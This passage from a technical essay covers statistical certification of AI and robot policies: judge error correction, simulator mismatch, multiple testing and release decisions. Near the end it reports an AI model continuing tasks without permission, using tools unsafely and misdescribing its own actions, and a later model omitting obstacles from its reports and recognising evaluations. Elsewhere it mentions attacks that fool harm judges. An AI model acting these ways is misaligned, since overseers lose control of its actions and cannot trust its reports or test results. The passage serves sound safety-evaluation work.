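If m and f are known exactly, p equals (r − f)/(1 − m − f). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, which dates from 1978, with m and f estimated from human-labelled responses. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because the denominator is then close to zero. A tester who measures the judge's error rates on one model and applies them to another must also assume that the rates are the same for both.

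The correction works poorly for rare failures. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses a judge to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers make the same point. The judge wrongly matched 3.2% of the pairs that made different points, so whenever it matches fewer than 3.2% of pairs, the study sets the corrected rate to zero. A judge of harmful responses with the same error rate would give L = 0 for nearly every policy that anyone would consider releasing.

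In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) turn the correction into a certification test. A model passes only if the share of its responses that are flagged is clearly below f + (1 − m − f)τ, after allowing for uncertainty in m and f. Suppose that τ is 0.0001, the judge misses 20% of failures (m) and f is 1%. The limit on the flagged share is then 0.010079, and a model that never fails would have a flagged share of 0.01. To distinguish the two, the tester must know f to within 0.00008, which requires more than four million harmless responses labelled by people. Without the judge, people could certify the model by reading 29,956 responses and finding no failures.

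Feng and colleagues derive the exact condition under which the judge helps. When failures are rare, this condition can hold only if the judge's false-alarm rate is roughly no higher than the failure rate. Their main simulated example uses a threshold of 25%, where a judge can be very useful. They caution that their approximations may lose accuracy when failures are rare.

### Checking flags and finding misses

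People can remove the false alarms by reading the flagged responses. Certifying a model at τ = 0.0001 takes 37,400 responses when the judge misses 20% of failures, and with f = 1%, people would have to read about 370 of them. The failures they confirm then give a lower bound that doesn't depend on f.

This check matters most when a search produced the flagged responses. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people read 6,642 responses that a judge had flagged and found 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless. The responses were to harmful requests, and most came from attacks on the models' safeguards. One attack generates up to 10,000 responses per request and keeps the one most likely to count as harmful, so it tends to select responses that the judge wrongly flags.

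Angell and colleagues used the same judge with an equivalent cut-off. Their requests were not attacks, so the share of false alarms may have been much lower. But the judge checked 10,000 responses to each query. If it wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, about 63% of safe queries would get at least one flag. For Olmo-3-7B, it flagged responses to only 18% of the queries, so its false-alarm rate for that model was at most about 1 in 50,000, assuming the rate was the same for every query. The rate could be higher for models that write differently.

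A mechanical check can sometimes replace the judge in computing a lower bound. *ScopeBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents stay within the limits set for a task. Its lower bound counts only the violations that a program can verify, and a separate, higher estimate adds the judge's flags. The forbidden-word check that Nazeri and colleagues used also needs no judge.

Missed failures are much harder to deal with because they are scattered among the unflagged responses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left these responses out because reading them would have used up the labelling budget. To show directly that fewer than one unflagged response in 10,000 is harmful, people would have to read about 30,000 of them, which is as much work as certifying the model without a judge.

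An easier way is to give the judge known failures and count how many it misses. If it catches 61 of 70, m is at most about 0.21 with 95% confidence, and the tester divides the upper bound by 0.79. The bound on m has its own chance of error, so the tester must split δ between the two bounds. This method works only if the known failures resemble the unknown ones. If the tester found them with the judge's help, they are all failures that the judge can detect, and m will look close to zero.

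The miss rate can also change with the style of the response. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that style changes raised it by up to 0.24 on the same dataset. They also got some judges to miss every harmful response by deliberately altering the responses. When the miss rate m is 1, the correction divides by zero and gives no upper bound below 1.

This can happen without an attacker. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. An automatic gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, which would normally give U = 0.03 at 95% confidence. People who read the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects, such as mishandled orders. The gate failed a conversation only if the software broke down or violated a fixed rule, and nobody had connected the gate to the judge that scored quality. In a later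 set of 220 conversations, the judge noted suspected bugs in 125, and the gate still passed all 220. Testing the judge alone would not have revealed the problem, so m has to describe the whole process that decides what counts as a failure.

### When the simulator or the conditions are wrong

For robots and cars, the test conditions usually come from a simulator. Vincent and colleagues give a simple correction for the difference between the simulated and real failure probabilities. If the real probability exceeds the simulated one by at most d, the upper bound U becomes U + d, with the same confidence. If the real probability may be lower by as much as d, the lower bound L becomes L − d, or zero if d is larger than L.

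The correction was tested on the simulated four-legged robot, with a starting position that varied more than the bound had assumed. The correction allowed for differences of 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.15, and the bounds held as often as required whenever the actual difference was within the allowance.

Those allowances are far too large for rare failures. If U is 0.0001 and d is 0.001, the corrected bound is 0.0011, which is eleven times U. More simulated runs can't reduce it below 0.001. To certify the real system at τ = 0.0001, the tester needs a d smaller than 0.0001.

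Vincent and colleagues say that d may be hard to specify. It is also hard to measure when failures are rare. If the policy never fails in simulation, showing that d is at most 0.00005 takes about 60,000 failure-free runs of the real system, twice as many as certifying the policy directly.

Conditions in use can also differ from those in the test, even when the simulator is accurate. In the crosswind example, where the policy fails when X is 4 or more, suppose the real wind has a standard deviation of 1.1 instead of 1. The failure probability then rises more than fourfold, from 0.000032 to 0.00014. With τ = 0.0001, the policy qualifies for certification under the test conditions but not under the real ones.

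A tester who knew only how far apart the two wind distributions were would have to add much more to U. The probability of any set of wind conditions differs by at most 0.046 between the two distributions, so the corrected upper bound is U + 0.046. This bound is valid but more than 300 times the true failure probability, because it has to allow for the whole difference falling on conditions where the policy fails.

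A limit on ratios is more useful. If no condition is more than c times as likely in use as in the test, the real failure probability is at most cU. With c = 3, a bound of 0.0001 becomes 0.0003. But the tester has to justify c for the rarest conditions, where there is least data. In the crosswind example, X = 4 is 3.6 times as likely under the wider distribution, and X = 6 is about 21 times as likely. The ratio keeps growing, so no single c covers every wind speed. There is also no finite c if a condition occurs in use but the simulator never produces it.

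### Replaying a found failure

A lower bound can remain valid under these changes more easily than an upper bound, because the tester can retry a known failure on the real system. If a developer releases a language model with the same weights and settings as in the test, a dangerous prompt keeps the same failure probability, so a sound lower bound for that prompt remains valid. The prompt's contribution to p still depends on how often people send it.

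For a car, the tester has to measure both the region's probability and the failure rate within it again. In the earlier example, the region had probability 0.002 in the simulator, all 60 fresh runs failed, and L was 0.0019. If the tester recreates conditions drawn from this region on a track ten times and the real car fails every time, then with 95% confidence it fails in at least 74% of such cases, however inaccurate the simulator was. If the region occurs in at least one real drive in 2,000, the new lower bound is 0.00037, which still justifies rejection at τ = 0.0001 but no longer at τ = 0.001.

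If the car passes all ten runs instead, it fails in at most 26% of such cases, and the simulated failures may have come from an error in the simulator. Either way, the tester learns a great deal about one suspected danger from only ten runs.

Replaying successful runs is much less informative than replaying failed ones. A tester with 30,000 simulated drives and no failures can recreate a few of those drives on the road, but the policy may still fail in conditions that the simulator never produced. Without a justified limit on the simulator's error, the tester has to establish the upper bound again with real drives.

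Jones and colleagues point out that a directed search can also find failures too rare to come up in practice. Even after replaying a failure successfully, the tester needs evidence of how often its conditions occur before using it to reject a policy at a threshold above zero.

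## Combining the two bounds in a decision to release

A developer with several candidate policies can use lower bounds that take little effort to compute to drop the worst ones, then spend most of the budget on upper bounds for the rest. The choice of method depends mainly on what the tester can access and which assumptions the tester can defend.

| Method | Bound | Access needed | Main assumption | Cost | Decision it can support |
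|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting failures | U and L (confidence) | Runs of the policy | Independent runs from the right distribution, with correct labels | About 3/τ clean runs to certify, 0.05/τ to reject a very bad policy | Certify or reject |
| Conservative Bayesian inference | Probability that p meets a target | Runs, plus evidence from before the test | The assessor's initial confidence is justified | Sometimes a quarter of the runs for counting, but far more after a failure | Certify |
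| Importance sampling | An estimate, which gives L when divided by 20 | Control over conditions with known probabilities | For the estimate, that the samples reach every important failure region | Often 10 to 1,000 times fewer runs than counting | Reject, or plan further tests |
| Mixing ordinary and targeted runs | U (confidence) | Control over conditions with known probabilities | The probabilities are correct | Usually close to counting | Certify |
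| Adding up found failures | L (sound) | Exact probability of each response | Correct labels | Low if a few responses make up most of p | Reject |
| Fresh runs in a suspected region | L (confidence) | A simulator and the region's probability | The region's probability is correct | A search, then perhaps 60 runs | Reject |
| Enclosing the failure region | U and L (confidence) | Control over conditions with known probabilities | More dangerous conditions never prevent a failure | About 1,000 runs in the car-following test | Certify or reject |
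| Abstraction and barrier functions | U or L (sound) | The policy's weights and the environment's equations | The equations are correct | No runs, but computation grows steeply with the number of variables | Certify or reject small controllers |

Counting failures is usually the only practical way to certify a large language model or a full driving system. There are more ways to reject such a system, because a single well-measured group of failures is enough.

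### Twenty candidates

Suppose a developer has 20 candidate policies and a threshold of τ = 0.0001. Fifteen of the policies fail once in 100 runs and five fail once in a million. The developer doesn't know this and wants at most a 5% chance of certifying any unsafe policy.

Testing each policy separately at 95% confidence doesn't achieve this. A policy just above the threshold has about a 5% chance of completing 29,956 runs without a failure. If all 20 were like that, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

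The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% equally among the tests. The chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of the separate chances, so the total stays within 5% even if the tests are related. With 20 tests, each gets δ = 0.0025 and needs 59,912 clean runs, or about 1.2 million in total.

Screening first takes far fewer:

1. The developer runs each policy 512 times and drops any that fails. This takes 10,240 runs.
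2. The developer divides the 5% among the survivors. If there are five, each gets δ = 0.01.
3. The developer certifies each survivor that completes 46,050 fresh runs without a failure. This takes 230,250 runs.

The total is 240,490 runs, about a fifth of the number the direct approach needs. With these 20 policies, exactly the five good ones pass the screen about 91% of the time.

Most of the saving comes from abandoning bad policies early, which doesn't require a separate screen. A developer who tested all 20 directly could stop each test at the first failure, because that policy can no longer pass. The bad policies would then take about 100 runs each, and the whole direct approach would average about 292,000. With the same early stopping, the screened version averages about 230,000 runs, which is lower because it divides the 5% by five instead of 20.

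Dividing by five is valid only if the certification runs are fresh. The screen picked these five policies because their first 512 runs had no failures, so counting those runs again would favour them. Reusing the runs here would have a small effect, raising the limit on total error from 5% to about 5.3%. The effect is much larger when a developer gives 20 policies the full 29,956 runs each and reports only one that had no failures, which brings the chance of error back to 64%. Testing that one policy on 29,956 fresh runs would reduce the chance to 5% again.

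A developer who needs only one policy can choose the most useful one that passed the screen and give it the whole 5%. That takes 40,196 runs, including those in the screen.

Another option is to fix an order for the survivors in advance and test each at the full 5% level, stopping as soon as one doesn't pass. A false certificate can occur only if the first unsafe policy in the order passes its test, so the probability of any false certificate is still at most 5%. Five survivors then need at most 149,780 runs. But one unlucky failure ends testing for every later policy. If each survivor had p = 0.00001, this method would certify 2.2 of the five on average, compared with 3.2 for the Bonferroni correction.

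### Good policies lost along the way

The screen rarely discards a good policy. The certification test that follows is much more likely to turn one down.

| p | Chance that the 512-run screen drops it | Chance that it fails the 46,050-run test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.05% | 4.5% |
| 0.00001 | 0.5% | 37% |
| 0.00005 | 2.5% | 90% |

The 5% limit on false certification doesn't cover screening errors. If all 20 policies were exactly at the threshold, the screen would drop one of them on average.

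A developer might also want at most a 5% chance of wrongly dropping any policy. If the developer rejects a policy after a single failure, the Bonferroni correction allows only 25 runs per policy, and a policy with p = 0.01 would survive 78% of the time. Giving each policy about 720 runs and rejecting it on the second failure works much better. This still catches a policy with p = 0.01 more than 99% of the time. But a policy with p = 0.001 survives 84% of the time instead of 60%, and every extra survivor increases the number of clean runs the others need.

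### How many certificates are false

A 5% limit on false certification doesn't mean that 95% of certificates are correct. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, measured the difference in offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on recorded runs instead of by trial and error. They certify the training data:

1. A network learns from pairs of short clips, each labelled to show which clip is safer. It then scores every recorded run.
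2. The program draws 200 recorded runs at random and learns whether each one exceeded a safety budget.
3. The program tests the top-scoring 15% of all the recorded runs. If it can conclude with 90% confidence that at most a quarter of them are unsafe, it tries a larger selection, and continues until a test fails.
4. A new policy learns to imitate the last selection that passed. If none passed, the program issues no certificate and falls back on a cautious selection.

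Haroon and Fleming repeated the second and third steps with thousands of fresh draws for each of several simulated robot tasks, and checked every certificate against the full data. Four of the tasks show how much the results varied:

| Task | Draws that produced a certificate | Draws that produced a false certificate | Share of certificates that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 49% | 0.2% | under 1% |
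| PointGoal1 | 65% | 4.3% | 7% |
| HalfCheetah | 24% | 4.7% | 20% |
| PointGoal2 | 5% | 4.7% | 100% |

The guarantee held in every case, because it only limits the third column to 10%. For PointGoal2, none of the program's candidate selections meets the limit, so any certificate would be false.

The share of certificates that are false is at most δ divided by the chance of issuing one. For PointGoal1, this limit is 0.1/0.65, or 15%. For PointGoal2 it is 200%, which gives no information. A developer with only one draw has to estimate the chance of issuing a certificate, which Haroon and Fleming do from the same 200 labels. The resulting limit was correct in all 24 combinations of task and network where at least a tenth of draws produced a certificate, but in only one of the other 16.

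The same thing can happen when a certifier tests finished policies. Suppose a certifier tests 1,000 policies separately on 29,956 runs each. Some have p = 0.000001 and deserve a certificate, and the rest are just above the threshold of 0.0001. The expected results are:

| Policies that deserve a certificate | Correct certificates | False certificates | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 485 | 25 | 5% |
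| 100 | 97 | 45 | 32% |
| 10 | 9.7 | 49.5 | 84% |

If the test conditions and labels are right, almost all false certificates go to policies whose failure rates are only slightly above the limit. A policy at three times the limit passes about once in 8,000 tests.

Haroon and Fleming's certificates also differ from an upper bound on p because they describe the training data. On the Swimmer task, only 14.5% of the selected runs were unsafe, but the policy trained on them had an average cost of 59 against a budget of 20. Conversely, the trained policies kept their average cost within budget on 12 of 15 tasks, but the program had certified the data for only four of those. This is partly because a recorded run with a cost of 26 counts as fully unsafe when the budget is 25.

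Their limit of 25% is also far above a rare-event threshold, and with a limit of 5% the program certified nothing. Only about 30 of the 200 labels fall in the first selection, and even if all 30 are safe, the upper bound on the unsafe share is still about 7%.

### Working on an undecided policy

If τ lies between L and U, the tester has to decide which bound to work on. An importance-sampling estimate can help with this choice, even though it is too unreliable to certify anything. A bad estimate may waste runs, but it can't cause a false certificate as long as the final bound comes from fresh runs and doesn't depend on the estimate.

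Suppose 10,000 clean runs give U = 0.0003 and a directed search gives L = 10⁻⁷, with τ = 0.0001. If the estimate is 0.00001, U is probably much too high. A policy with that failure probability would pass a fresh test of 29,956 runs 74% of the time, so the test is worth trying. If the estimate is 0.0002, the policy would pass only once in 400 attempts, so the tester should look for more failures and measure how common they are, which might raise L above τ.

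A very low L may also mean that the tester searched in the wrong way. In the experiments by Nazeri and colleagues, the tree search sometimes found almost no failures where a few random samples found many. Testers may also have left out a whole kind of failure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that the tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to build new tests, improved the model's alignment and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

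If U is too high, the way to lower it depends on how it was obtained. If it came from counting failures in test runs, the tester needs more runs without a failure. If it came from a proof, a finer model may be enough. Bacci and Parker, for example, reduced a bound from 0.62 to 0.031 by grouping the states more carefully. But if most of U is an allowance for errors in the simulator, the tester has to collect evidence from the real system.

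Limited, supervised use is one way to collect evidence from real conditions. If the bound U = 0.0003 holds under those conditions, 1,000 uses would produce at most 0.3 failures on average. If the developer then retrains the policy, the count for certification starts again.

### Training between two certificates

Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, use a gap between two certificates to decide what a policy should practise. They work with two simulated tasks, a four-legged robot called Ant and a pole balanced on a cart. Their procedure is as follows:

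1. They train a policy for 100,000 episodes. A second network learns to compress each camera image into a short list of numbers, so that similar states end up close together.
2. They record 1,000 runs and use them to draw two boundaries in this compressed space. The strict boundary encloses states that look safe with little tolerance for failure, and the generous one encloses a larger region.
3. They treat states between the boundaries as "tentatively unsafe" and find the starting positions that lead to them.
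4. They train the policy for another 100,000 episodes from those starting positions, then draw the boundaries again.

For each policy, Prashant and Easwaran report two numbers, ε₁ and ε₂, which they call lower and upper bounds on the probability of breaking the safety rules:

| Task | After the first phase | After more ordinary training | After training between the boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.11 and 0.41 | 0.20 and 0.45 | 0.09 and 0.18 |
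| Pole on a cart | 0.21 and 0.48 | 0.21 and 0.43 | 0.10 and 0.15 |

But ε₁ isn't a lower bound on p. Prashant and Easwaran define it as a level that the failure probability stays below, and they calculate both numbers from the same formula:

ε = (k + d − 1 + √(2k ln(1/δ) + 2(d − 1) ln(1/δ))) / N.

Here N is the number of runs, k is the number that broke the rules, and d is the number of adjustable values in the boundary. The result is never less than the observed failure rate, k/N, but a lower confidence bound should normally be below it.

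For example, with their values of N = 1,000 and δ = 0.001 and a boundary with two adjustable values, the formula gives 0.0047 if no run fails, although the policy may never fail. If 100 runs fail, it gives 0.138, while the Clopper-Pearson lower bound at the same confidence is about 0.07.

ε₁ is a stricter tolerance for a smaller region. The true failure probability p may be below both ε₁ and ε₂, so a tester can't reject a policy just because ε₁ is above τ. Narrowing the distance between ε₁ and ε₂ doesn't necessarily mean we know p more precisely, because that distance isn't the gap between L and U.

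The training method may still be useful. Both numbers fell further than with ordinary training, and Ant's average reward rose from 0.62 to 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. A tester could measure how much p fell by counting failures of the old and new policies on fresh runs from the same distribution.

### Which error matters more

The case for conservative upper bounds rests on how much harm a single failure can do. Suppose each run of a policy brings a benefit worth $1 and each failure does $10,000 of harm. Expected benefit and harm are equal at p = 0.0001, so that is a natural choice for τ. Rejecting a perfect policy then gives up $1 per run, while releasing a policy with p = 0.01 loses $99 per run on average. On this reasoning, Arief and colleagues are right to put the upper bound first, and it makes sense to penalise underestimates of p more than overestimates, as Parulekar and Liu do in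 one of their settings.

However, the usual tests are already very strict with dangerous policies, and good policies bear the cost. A policy with p = 0.01 has practically no chance of completing 29,956 clean runs. For policies nearer the threshold, the balance looks quite different:

| p | Net value of releasing it, per run | Chance of the wrong decision | Expected loss per run |
|---|---|---|---|
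| 0.00005 | gain of $0.50 | 78% (rejected) | $0.39 |
| 0.0002 | loss of $1.00 | 0.25% (certified) | $0.0025 |

If both kinds of policy are equally common, wrongful rejections do about 150 times as much harm as wrongful releases. The objection to rejecting useful policies is therefore strong, at least when the estimates of harm are sound. Rejecting a useful policy for driverless cars can lead to deaths, because people keep driving themselves in the meantime.

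Estimates of harm are often weak. A developer may not foresee the worst consequences of a failure, and the people harmed may get none of the benefit. Both are good reasons to count a failure as costing more than $10,000. A higher cost is mainly a reason to lower τ. Lowering δ is a poor substitute because it makes the test harder for every policy to pass without changing the acceptable failure rate.

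A longer test can reduce both errors. The plan that allows 17 failures in about 255,000 runs passes the policy with p = 0.00005 about 90% of the time, with the same 5% limit on false certification. Much of the disagreement is then about whether the developer should pay for the extra runs, unless they are so expensive or slow that someone has to accept a higher risk of either false certification or rejecting an acceptable policy.

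### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release a new language model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what it had done.

The evidence consisted of observed failures and a comparison with an earlier model. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that testers saw the model continue tasks without asking permission, use external tools when it was unsafe, and describe its own actions inaccurately. Jain said that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, which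 adds that the original report didn't name the evaluations.

The observed failures are closest to the evidence behind a lower bound, because they show that p is above zero. If testers knew how often the failures occurred under realistic conditions, they could calculate L and compare it with τ. The public reports give neither a failure rate nor a threshold, so the decision seems to have been a screen that used judgement in place of τ. That is enough to justify holding a model back, because a rule that releases a policy only when U is below τ doesn't require the developer to show that L is above τ.

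The decision also had a drawback. Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and "laziness", a tendency to give up when a task gets difficult, and said that GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. CBS News also reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the industry needs to slow down, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea. Opponents argue that the risks are overstated and that restrictions could help China overtake the United States.

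A release needs a different kind of evidence, an upper bound on the failure rate. For the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as another OpenAI model, Sol. If no task had ended in failure and the judge had missed nothing, the simulation would have given U = 0.000055 at 95% confidence. But Astra did receive flags, and the comparison with Sol doesn't give an upper bound for Astra unless we also have one for Sol.

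OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI's summary, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes it as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. A developer who judges each model against the last can let standards slip gradually. If each release is allowed to fail 10% more often than the one before, the failure rate could be 2.6 times as high after ten releases. Keeping τ fixed across releases would prevent this.

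According to the same summary, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated. This weakens any upper bound from test runs, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during the test than in use.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) announces stricter requirements, including safety cases, and accepts that they will slow releases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given context. Developers usually prepare one before a major decision, and an independent reviewer checks it. An upper bound on p could be part of that evidence, but the developer would also have to defend the threshold, the failure labels and the match between test conditions and actual use.
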